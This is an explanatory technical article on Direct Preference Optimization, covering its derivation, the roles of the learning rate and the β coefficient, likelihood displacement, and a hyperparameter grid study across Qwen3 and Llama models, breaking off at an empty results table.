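# Learning rate and reference policy in Direct Preference Optimization

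## How DPO works, and where the learning rate and the reference policy enter

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on prompts that each come with two answers, one of which a person or an AI model has judged better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a second, fixed model called the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with a single loss function.

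The original paper reported good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings an experimenter fixes before training. But in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that it took people until about the autumn of 2023 to work out which data and settings made DPO work.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model under 18 combinations of settings, and the worst combinations left it worse than the model they had started from. Bad settings can also make DPO look weaker than a competing method. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) found that ORPO, a method without a reference policy, lost its reported lead over DPO once they tuned a single DPO coefficient, β.

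### The two stages of training

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes prompts with good example answers and trains the model to give high probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers. The result is called the SFT model. SFT uses only examples to imitate, so the model gets no direct signal about which answers to avoid.

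Preference training comes second and supplies that signal. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For the prompt "Why does ice float?", the chosen answer might be that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. The rejected answer might be that ice floats because it is cold. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset that many DPO experiments use, GPT-4 scored the answers, and those scores determined which were chosen and which were rejected. The preference stage usually uses much less data than SFT. Mahadik and colleagues, for example, used about 1.9 million examples for SFT and about 259,000 pairs for DPO.

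The literature calls the model in training the policy, a term borrowed from reinforcement learning. Here it means a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. These products get very small. If a model gives each of 30 tokens a probability of one quarter, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. The natural logarithm is easier to work with. It turns the product into a sum, which is about −42 in this example.

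### From preferences to a loss

Write x for the prompt, y for an answer, and y_c and y_r for the chosen and rejected answers. The derivation starts with an assumption about where preferences come from. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every answer has a numerical reward r(x, y) and that the difference between two rewards fixes the odds of one answer beating the other:

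$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below relies on this.

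Now suppose the reward is known. RLHF looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi} \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the policy generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the SFT model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours answers that are improbable under the reference. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, the policy can drift to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where high scores are unreliable, or collapse into repetitive text.

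This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi} \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This would be another KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1 over all answers. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between π and the rescaled denominator, minus log Z(x), and π has no influence on log Z(x). Since a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, the best policy is the rescaled denominator itself:

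$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted by reward. A smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If one answer has a reward 1 higher than another, reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability under the ideal policy, however high its reward.

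The formula is no use for training as it stands, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The term log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. It cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards. The rest of the reward, β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is called the implicit reward.

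The last step puts the trainable policy π in place of the ideal one and asks for the parameters under which the recorded preferences are most probable. For one pair this means minimising

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \big(\log \pi(y_c|x) - \log \pi(y_r|x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)\big)$$

and a training run minimises the average of L over the dataset. The first bracket is the policy margin, the second the reference margin, and Δ the relative margin. In Lambert's lecture the code for all this is four lines long: two subtractions for the two margins, a third for their difference, and the logarithm of the sigmoid.

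The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty. Training never measures how far the policy has moved from the reference across all the answers it could write. The reference contributes only one fixed number per pair, its margin. The learning rate does not appear in the derivation, which identifies the policy that minimizes the loss but not how a run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps approaches that policy, or how close it gets.

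### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

An optimiser lowers the loss by following its gradient, the list of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each parameter. The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which equals σ(−z), and the frozen reference has no parameters to differentiate. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\nabla L = -\,\beta \cdot w \cdot \big(\nabla \log \pi(y_c|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r|x)\big), \qquad w = \sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

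The term in brackets gives the direction of the update, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. The gradient weight w, between 0 and 1, scales the pair's contribution. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide gap and falls towards 0 as the relative margin grows. β appears both as a plain multiplier and inside w. The reference policy appears only inside w, so it affects how much each pair contributes relative to the others in the data, but not the direction of a single pair's gradient.

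Suppose that, for the ice question, the reference gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −38. The reference margin is −4, so the worse answer is more probable under the reference, perhaps only because it is shorter. Training usually starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference. The policy margin is then also −4, the relative margin is 0, the loss is log 2 (about 0.693) and the weight is 1/2. Every pair in the dataset starts with this same loss and weight, whatever β is, including pairs that the SFT model already ranks correctly. If the reference is some other model, the relative margins differ from zero before the first step, and the pairs start with unequal weights.

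Suppose that later in training the policy gives the chosen answer −40 and the rejected one −46. The policy margin is now 6 and the relative margin 10. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.8, which puts them 1 apart, so the modelled probability that the chosen answer wins is 73%. The same relative margin looks quite different at other values of β:

| β | β × relative margin | Loss | Gradient weight w | β × w | β × w at the start |
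|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.027 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.25 |

At β = 0.5 the pair now adds almost nothing to the gradient, while at β = 0.01 its gradient weight is still almost as large as at the start. A low β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference before the gradient weights shrink, which is consistent with β's role in the theory.

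The loss depends on the policy's log-probabilities only through the relative margin. If the policy had ended at −45 for the chosen answer and −51 for the rejected one, the relative margin would again be 10 and the loss would be the same, even though the chosen answer would be about 20 times less probable than under the reference. Lambert points to a real DPO run in which the gap between the two answers widened while the log-probability of the chosen one gradually fell.

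### The vocabulary of a training run

The optimiser averages the gradient over a batch of pairs, changes the parameters a little, and takes the next batch. Each change is a step, and one pass through all the data is an epoch. Mahadik and colleagues trained on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch in batches of 128, which makes about 469 steps.

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. In the plainest form of gradient descent the movement is the learning rate times the gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative of it instead. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and move the parameter by

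$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\text{average gradient}}{\sqrt{\text{average squared gradient}}}$$

against the direction of the average gradient. (Adam's two decay constants also bear the name β in most papers and have nothing to do with the β of DPO.) The fraction rarely exceeds 1 in size, so the learning rate is roughly the furthest that any parameter can move in one step. Multiplying every gradient by ten multiplies top and bottom alike and leaves the step as it was.

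At the first step of an ordinary DPO run, all pairs have weight 1/2, so β scales the entire gradient by one common factor, which Adam divides out. Under Adam, runs at β = 0.5 and β = 0.01 therefore start at practically the same speed, even though their values in the table's "β × w at the start" column differ by a factor of fifty. The effect of β appears later, when the weights of different pairs have diverged.

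The learning rate normally follows a schedule. During warm-up it rises from near zero to its peak, because the first gradients are the least reliable and large early steps can destabilise training. Afterwards it stays constant or decays. Mahadik and colleagues increased it over the first 10% of steps and then decreased it linearly. With a peak of 1 × 10⁻⁶, the learning rates of all 469 steps add up to about 0.00023, which is roughly the furthest any one parameter could move during the run. The peak in their SFT stage was thirty times higher, at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

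A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer steps per epoch. The usual advice, which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) repeats, is to raise the learning rate and lengthen the warm-up when the batch grows substantially.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, with a linear warm-up over the first 150 steps, or 9,600 pairs. They raised β to 0.5 for one task, summarising Reddit posts. Their optimiser was RMSprop, which predates Adam and also divides by the root of an average squared gradient. It lacks Adam's correction for running averages that start at zero. Kingma and Ba found that without this correction the early steps can be very large, and training often diverges when the averages cover many past steps. A slow warm-up gives some protection against this.

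### Scoring the trained model

The loss is a poor measure of the quality of the model's answers, so experimenters rely on separate tests. In the most common kind, an AI judge compares the model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. AlpacaEval, a widely used example, has 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 as both baseline and judge.

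Such judges tend to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how its length compares with the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero in the fitted regression gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. For the same model and requests, this rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction matters for DPO because preference training often makes answers longer.

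Elo ratings, which come from chess, put many models on one scale. The best-known ratings of language models come from a website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site then computes ratings with methods that include the Bradley–Terry model, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). A lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of

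$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

which is the formula from the DPO derivation in other units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of reward. Mahadik and colleagues computed Elo ratings with an AI judge in place of the visitors. In their runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, a win probability of 73.3%, while the best and worst settings lay some 295 points apart, or 84.5%.

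Static benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, so they need no judge. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in school mathematics and counts an answer as correct if it matches the right number exactly. HellaSwag offers several continuations of a short scene, and ARC-Challenge asks multiple-choice science questions. On these last two, the model usually doesn't write an answer. Instead, the testing software selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A DPO run can therefore shift a benchmark score by changing the probabilities of sentences that the model would never write in conversation. It can also improve the model's conversation without changing the score.

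## Why DPO is sensitive to the size of its training steps

In the theory behind DPO, the parameter β controls how far the trained model may move from the reference policy. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps also control much of that distance, partly because of the optimiser and partly because of the loss.

### What β does to the first steps

The DPO gradient contains β as a factor, so under plain gradient descent halving β halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would. Kruzhilov (2026) checked this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Across a twentyfold range of β, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%.

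As a result, very small values of β keep the policy close to the reference, although in theory a weaker pull towards the reference should let it move further. In Kruzhilov's runs, all at the same learning rate, the final KL divergence from the reference was largest at β = 0.002, at 0.83 per token. It was 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest values of β the model hardly moved.

Kruzhilov accounts for the peak with a stopping tolerance τ. Suppose a pair stops having any effect once β × w, the factor that scales its gradient, falls below τ. The tolerance stands for everything that ends learning in practice, such as noise in the gradient, a decaying learning rate or a limited number of steps. Solving β × σ(−βΔ) = τ for the relative margin gives

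$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is 2τ or less, the factor is already at or below the tolerance at the start, where w = 1/2, so the policy doesn't move. The stopping margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks at larger β. Fitting τ to the runs gives about 0.0006, so the policy should not move when β is below about 0.0012 and should move furthest when β is near 0.003. Because τ was fitted to the same runs, their agreement with these predictions is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation.

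Most DPO runs use Adam, which divides out a constant factor such as β almost completely. The exception comes from a tiny constant ε that implementations add to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The update then becomes

$$\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon/\beta}$$

where m̂ and v̂ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, computed without the factor β. The only β left is in the term ε/β. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Kruzhilov estimated from logged gradients that this term would halve the early steps at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the Qwen3 model. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different design, the figure was 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The standard range of β runs from 0.01 to 0.2, and even its lower end is about 900 times the higher of these two thresholds. At such values the leftover term is negligible. The estimates come from runs that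 trained only small matrices added to the model (the LoRA technique). Full training could shift them, but there is plenty of room.

Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the DPO loss by β, which leaves the best policy unchanged and removes the factor from the gradient. To get the same steps as before under plain gradient descent, one then multiplies the learning rate by β. Conversely, anyone who keeps the ordinary loss and wants equal first steps at every β has to set the learning rate in proportion to 1/β. That rule makes sense for plain gradient descent, where Kruzhilov confirmed that the matched runs nearly coincide. Under Adam the factor is already gone, so the same rule would make the first steps at β = 0.01 ten times larger than at β = 0.1. (This last point is an inference from the update formula, not one of Kruzhilov's results.)

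### When a pair stops contributing

Under Adam, β makes its difference later in the run, through the gradient weight w = σ(−βΔ). Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, work through an example in which β times the relative margin is 2. The weight is then 0.119, down from 0.5 at the start. Because the weight depends only on the product, a pair reaches this point at a relative margin of 20 nats when β = 0.1, but only at 200 nats when β = 0.01. (A nat is a difference of 1 in natural log-probability.)

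Twenty nats is not much over a whole answer. The table assumes that both answers have 300 tokens and that the chosen answer gains as much log-probability as the rejected one loses. Its figures are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| β | Relative margin at which w = 0.119 | Change in log-probability per token | Probability of each chosen token | Probability of each rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
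| 0.5 | 4 nats | 0.007 | +0.7% | −0.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 nats | 0.033 | +3.4% | −3.3% |
| 0.01 | 200 nats | 0.33 | +40% | −28% |

At β = 0.1, changing each token's probability by about 3% is enough to cut a pair's weight to a quarter of its initial value. At β = 0.01, the model has to change much more for the weight to fall that far.

Adam undoes this brake only slowly as it scales the shrinking gradients back up. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With its usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand, which is more steps than many DPO runs take. When the weights of all pairs fall together, the numerator shrinks well before the denominator does, so the updates get smaller.

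The number of steps a pair needs to reach that point depends on the learning rate. Kruzhilov's logs allow a rough ceiling, although the following calculation is not in that paper. Early in one Qwen3 run, the gradient of a batch's average relative margin had a length of about 180, across 33 million trainable parameters. If every parameter moved by the full learning rate in the most favourable direction, the average relative margin would rise by at most

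$$\text{learning rate} \times \sqrt{33{,}000{,}000} \times 180 \;\approx\; \text{learning rate} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

The upper limit is therefore 1 nat per step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 10 nats at 10⁻⁵. At β = 0.1, two steps at the higher rate could in principle reduce a batch's weight to 0.119. Real steps fall short of this limit because Adam's running average mixes the gradients of different batches, but the limit rose during this run as the gradients grew.

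### The argument that DPO is fragile

The optimiser explains why the learning rate controls how fast the model changes, but the usual explanation for why going too far does so much damage is the loss. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can improve while both answers become less probable. If the labels are consistent, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, however large it already is. Each log-probability is a sum over the tokens of an answer, often hundreds of them, so a slight change in the model can add up to tens of nats. If this is right, the loss does little to determine where training ends, and the learning rate and stopping time do part of the regularising that the theory assigns to β.

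### The chosen answer can become less probable

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of chosen answers "likelihood displacement". They found it even when they trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, such as "Yes" preferred to "No". In every case the probability of the chosen token dropped during training, by between 0.21 and 0.96. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" gained probability, so the meaning changed little. In OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the model shifted towards "Yes", the opposite answer.

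A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a vector it computes for the text so far and the token's own vector. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. A DPO step moves the text vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which cancels whatever the two have in common. For example, "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, so the direction that remains may have little to do with negation. The tokens whose scores rise most are those whose vectors best align with that direction.

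For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two answers. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by this score. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups where the two answers were more similar, and gained probability in the groups where they were least similar.

The same mechanism can do harm. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model had written. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless for general instruction following, since DPO has worked well there.

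Displacement occurs even in the paper's mathematical analysis, which assumes infinitely small steps, so a lower learning rate can't eliminate it. A lower rate can limit how far displacement progresses before the run ends, although this is an inference from the analysis that these experiments didn't measure.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) built an artificial model with 4 prompts and 10 possible answers and trained it with DPO for 500 epochs. At first the chosen answers gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. Later the chosen answers also lost probability, while answers that appeared in none of the pairs gained it. The result in such a system therefore depends on when training stops.

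Their explanation is less convincing than their observation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the gradient for the rejected answer grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, while the gradient for the chosen answer vanishes. With respect to log-probabilities, however, the two gradients always have the same size, β × w, because the chain rule multiplies the growing gradient by the shrinking probability, which cancels the growth. (This objection is not in the paper.) The overlap between the two answers, which Yan and colleagues also mention, seems to better explain why the chosen answer's probability falls along with the rejected answer's, and it agrees with what Razin and colleagues found.

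In real models the effects were milder. Yan and colleagues trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. The log-probability of rejected answers fell most slowly when the model had written both answers in each pair. In the 13-billion-parameter model, training on these pairs raised the share of solutions with full marks from 32.2% to 37.1%, while training on pairs written entirely by others lowered it to 26.8%. In the 33-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of pairs gave results less than one percentage point apart.

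### With consistent labels, the loss has no minimum

Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a dataset records many of their votes. The average loss is lowest when the modelled probability of A winning is also 0.8, which happens when β times the relative margin is log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, the best relative margin is therefore about 14 nats. If training overshoots this value, the gradient pushes the margin back down.

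Preference datasets usually record one verdict per pair. If answer A won that single comparison, the loss is lowest when the modelled probability of A winning is 1, which requires an infinite relative margin. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy therefore gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, which sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy.

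"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" tests DPO on an artificial problem with three possible answers and one recorded verdict for each pair. Training used Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with several strengths of regularisation. At every strength, DPO put all the probability on the winning answer. The paper's alternative, IPO, avoids this by giving the relative margin a finite target.

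RLHF has the same problem in theory, since its reward model uses the same Bradley–Terry loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is smaller in practice because people regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the extreme rewards that would best fit the data. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. A comparison by Yan and colleagues is consistent with this argument. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, using the same 33-billion-parameter architecture. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose steadily, while the DPO policy's fluctuated and showed more signs of overfitting.

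Normal DPO training of a language model, however, is much less extreme than 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The model typically sees each pair one to three times, at a learning rate about ten thousand times lower. It also has to fit tens of thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so it can't increase each margin independently. A run therefore won't necessarily collapse, even though the loss has no minimum. Without a minimum, the end point depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how quickly the gradient weights shrink, which β affects. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues list early stopping as an extra form of regularisation.

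### Small changes per token add up

If the log-probability of every token shifts by 0.05, the log-probability of a 60-token answer changes by 3 nats and that of a 600-token answer by 30. At β = 0.1, the change in the longer answer alone could exceed the 20-nat margin at which a pair contributes little to the gradient, while the change in the shorter answer would have little effect on the pair's contribution.

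If this argument is right, DPO should be less sensitive to the learning rate when answers are very short. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes DPO training on paraphrase detection, where the chosen and rejected answers were the right and wrong labels. The learning rate made little difference, though the lowest value tested, 5 × 10⁻⁶, did slightly better than the others. Differences between values of β were also modest. These results fit the argument but aren't strong support for it, because the task differs from open-ended conversation in many other ways and a classification score doesn't measure whether a model still writes coherent paragraphs.

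Some methods replace the sum with an average by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This is length normalisation. The best-known example is SimPO, which has no reference policy. It uses much larger values of β than DPO, and the two scales are easy to confuse. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which compares many preference methods, lists candidate values of 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and 2 to 8 for SimPO. If both answers have L tokens, then

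$$\beta_{\text{sum}}\,\big(\log \pi(y_c|x) - \log \pi(y_r|x)\big) = (L\,\beta_{\text{sum}})\left(\frac{\log \pi(y_c|x)}{L} - \frac{\log \pi(y_r|x)}{L}\right)$$

so the β for averages is L times the β for sums. At 300 tokens, a β of 0.01 on summed log-probabilities equals a β of 3 on averages. DPO's range of 0.01 to 0.1 becomes 3 to 30, and SimPO's range of 2 to 8 becomes roughly 0.007 to 0.027 on DPO's scale. By this measure SimPO's values sit at or below the low end of DPO's. The conversion only puts the two numbers on one scale, since SimPO also leaves out the reference and demands a minimum margin.

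No single factor works when the two answers differ in length. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 400, and a β of 3 is applied to per-token averages, each chosen token is weighted by 3/200, or 0.015, and each rejected token by half that. Ordinary DPO weights every token equally, so the longer answer has more influence on the relative margin.

Length normalisation doesn't remove the sensitivity to step size. For answers of equal length, it only rescales β, and Adam's first steps hardly depend on β. The SimPO paper, whose method uses length normalisation, still reports that the learning rate is the setting that matters most.

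### What failure looks like

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), on the code page for *SimPO*, warn that a large learning rate such as 10⁻⁵ can make a model write incoherent sentences or "completely repetitive responses". They call the learning rate the most critical hyperparameter for preference optimisation in general. Their released models used rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, so these problems can appear at ten times the highest rate they chose. A rate of 10⁻⁵ is ordinary in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Mahadik and colleagues used three times as much in their SFT stage.

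The contrast with SFT makes sense given how the two losses work. SFT rewards the model for giving high probability to good text, so an incoherent model would do badly. A preference loss only compares the probabilities of two fixed answers. It can be very low even when both answers have become very improbable, and it doesn't measure which text has become more probable instead. The displaced probability may plausibly go to repetitive text, but the displacement experiments described above don't show whether it does.

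Failures can also be much less visible than this. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the loss fell throughout training while the model lost half of its refusals, and Mahadik and colleagues found validation loss a poor guide for choosing settings. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback under plain gradient descent, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but the two models' KL divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their length-controlled win rates by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends on β times the relative margin, so the run with the smaller β needs about twice the margin to reach the same loss.

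A loss that stays close to its starting value of 0.693 is ambiguous for the same reason. The policy may have barely moved, or it may have moved a lot while β is small. At β = 0.001, a relative margin of 100 nats still gives a loss of 0.644.

The share of held-out pairs that a model ranks correctly isn't much more informative. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports this accuracy for learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, two values of β and one to three epochs. All twelve results lie between 78.1% and 80.5%. Ranking accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a relative margin of 2 nats counts the same as one of 200. Tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers gives an earlier sign of drift and adds almost no computation, because the training code already calculates it. It can't distinguish harmless displacement from harmful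 displacement, which requires reading the text the model generates.

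## How results vary over a grid of learning rates and β values

The theory behind DPO doesn't specify a learning rate, so people have to find good settings by trial. Mahadik and colleagues did this with 142 DPO runs, which took about 11,800 H100 GPU-hours, including evaluation.

### The runs and their scores

The experiments used five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models from Meta with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model went through the same SFT stage and then one epoch of DPO (about 2,031 steps) on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset from the Olmo project. For the Qwen3 models, the DPO stage was repeated on UltraFeedback.

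The team trained every model with the same nine settings: learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶, each with a β of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. For Qwen3 on Dolci, they added settings where good results seemed likely outside this range. The 4B model had 18 settings, with learning rates from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β up to 0.08. The 14B model had 17, with learning rates down to 8 × 10⁻⁸. The two smallest models had only one extra setting each.

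The evaluation used eleven benchmarks. Four use an AI judge to test conversation. These are Elo ratings, length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. In the last two, the judge compares each trained model with its own SFT model. The other seven benchmarks are static and include GSM8K, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact formatting instructions. Two judge models separately graded all the conversations.

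To combine benchmarks with different scales, the team subtracted each benchmark's mean over the settings and divided by its standard deviation. The average of these standardised scores over the four conversation tests is called the chat score below, the average over the other seven the static score, and the average over all eleven the combined score. To measure the cost of a poor choice they used regret:

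$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

The best setting has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. If the scores run from −0.8 to 1.2 and the chosen setting scores 0.2, the regret is 0.5. A regret of 1 can mean a ruined model or one slightly worse than the best, depending on how far apart the best and worst settings are. Standardising has a similar drawback, because a benchmark on which all settings score nearly alike counts as much as one with large differences, even if its small differences are mostly noise.

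### A bad setting can cost more than DPO gains

For the 4B model, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, while the gain from DPO was 176. If the best setting produced that gain, the worst one ended about 119 points below the SFT model and would win about a third of comparisons against it.

The 295-point gap arose among ordinary settings, with learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁶ and β between 0.01 and 0.08. All the rates are below 10⁻⁵, the value at which Meng and colleagues warn of incoherent text. Someone who copied a plausible setting from another project could easily have chosen one that performed badly.

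### Validation loss is a poor guide

The usual way to choose settings in machine learning is to hold back some data and take the run with the lowest loss on it. Mahadik and colleagues held back 1,300 Dolci pairs. Choosing by the loss on these pairs gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat score, 0.50 on the static score and 0.53 on the combined score. At 0.6B, this method gave the setting with the worst chat score.

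They also compared whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Pooled over the five sizes, the correlation between low validation loss and a good score was between 0.10 and 0.18, depending on which score was used.

The loss is unreliable partly because its values aren't comparable across different values of β, so the team also ranked the learning rates separately within each β. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlations with the combined score were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67. The loss was therefore still unreliable within a single β, although each comparison involved only a few learning rates.

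The share of pairs that the model ranks correctly during training tracks the combined score closely only in the smaller models. Within each β, the correlation between the two was 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 at the three larger sizes. Checking this measure on a small model therefore doesn't show that it will work on a large one. Choosing β by this measure also tends to select a value at the edge of the range. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports a grid search on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in which ranking accuracy was always highest at the smallest β, 0.01.

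An earlier experiment by Mahadik and colleagues suggests that validation loss is a poor guide to chat performance. Before building the grids, they ran an automatic search for the learning rate and β with the lowest validation loss, using 20 trials per model size. For the 4B model, the search selected a learning rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, 65 times the rate that later gave the best chat score on the grid. Of the 19 trials with complete results, this one had the best static score but ranked 16th for chat. Averaged over the model sizes, low validation loss had a correlation of 0.67 with the static score and only 0.16 with the chat score.

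The search started from SFT models trained with a slightly different loss, so its numbers shouldn't be compared directly with those from the grids, but the pattern is plausible. Large steps reduce the loss on held-out pairs and do little harm to scores on tests that mostly compare the probabilities of given answers, but they worsen the text the model generates.

### Chat and static benchmarks have different optima

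The main grids show the same pattern for the larger models. This table gives the best learning rate and β for each Qwen3 model on Dolci. An arrow marks a learning rate at the upper or lower end of the range the team tried.

| Model | Best chat score | Best static score | Best combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
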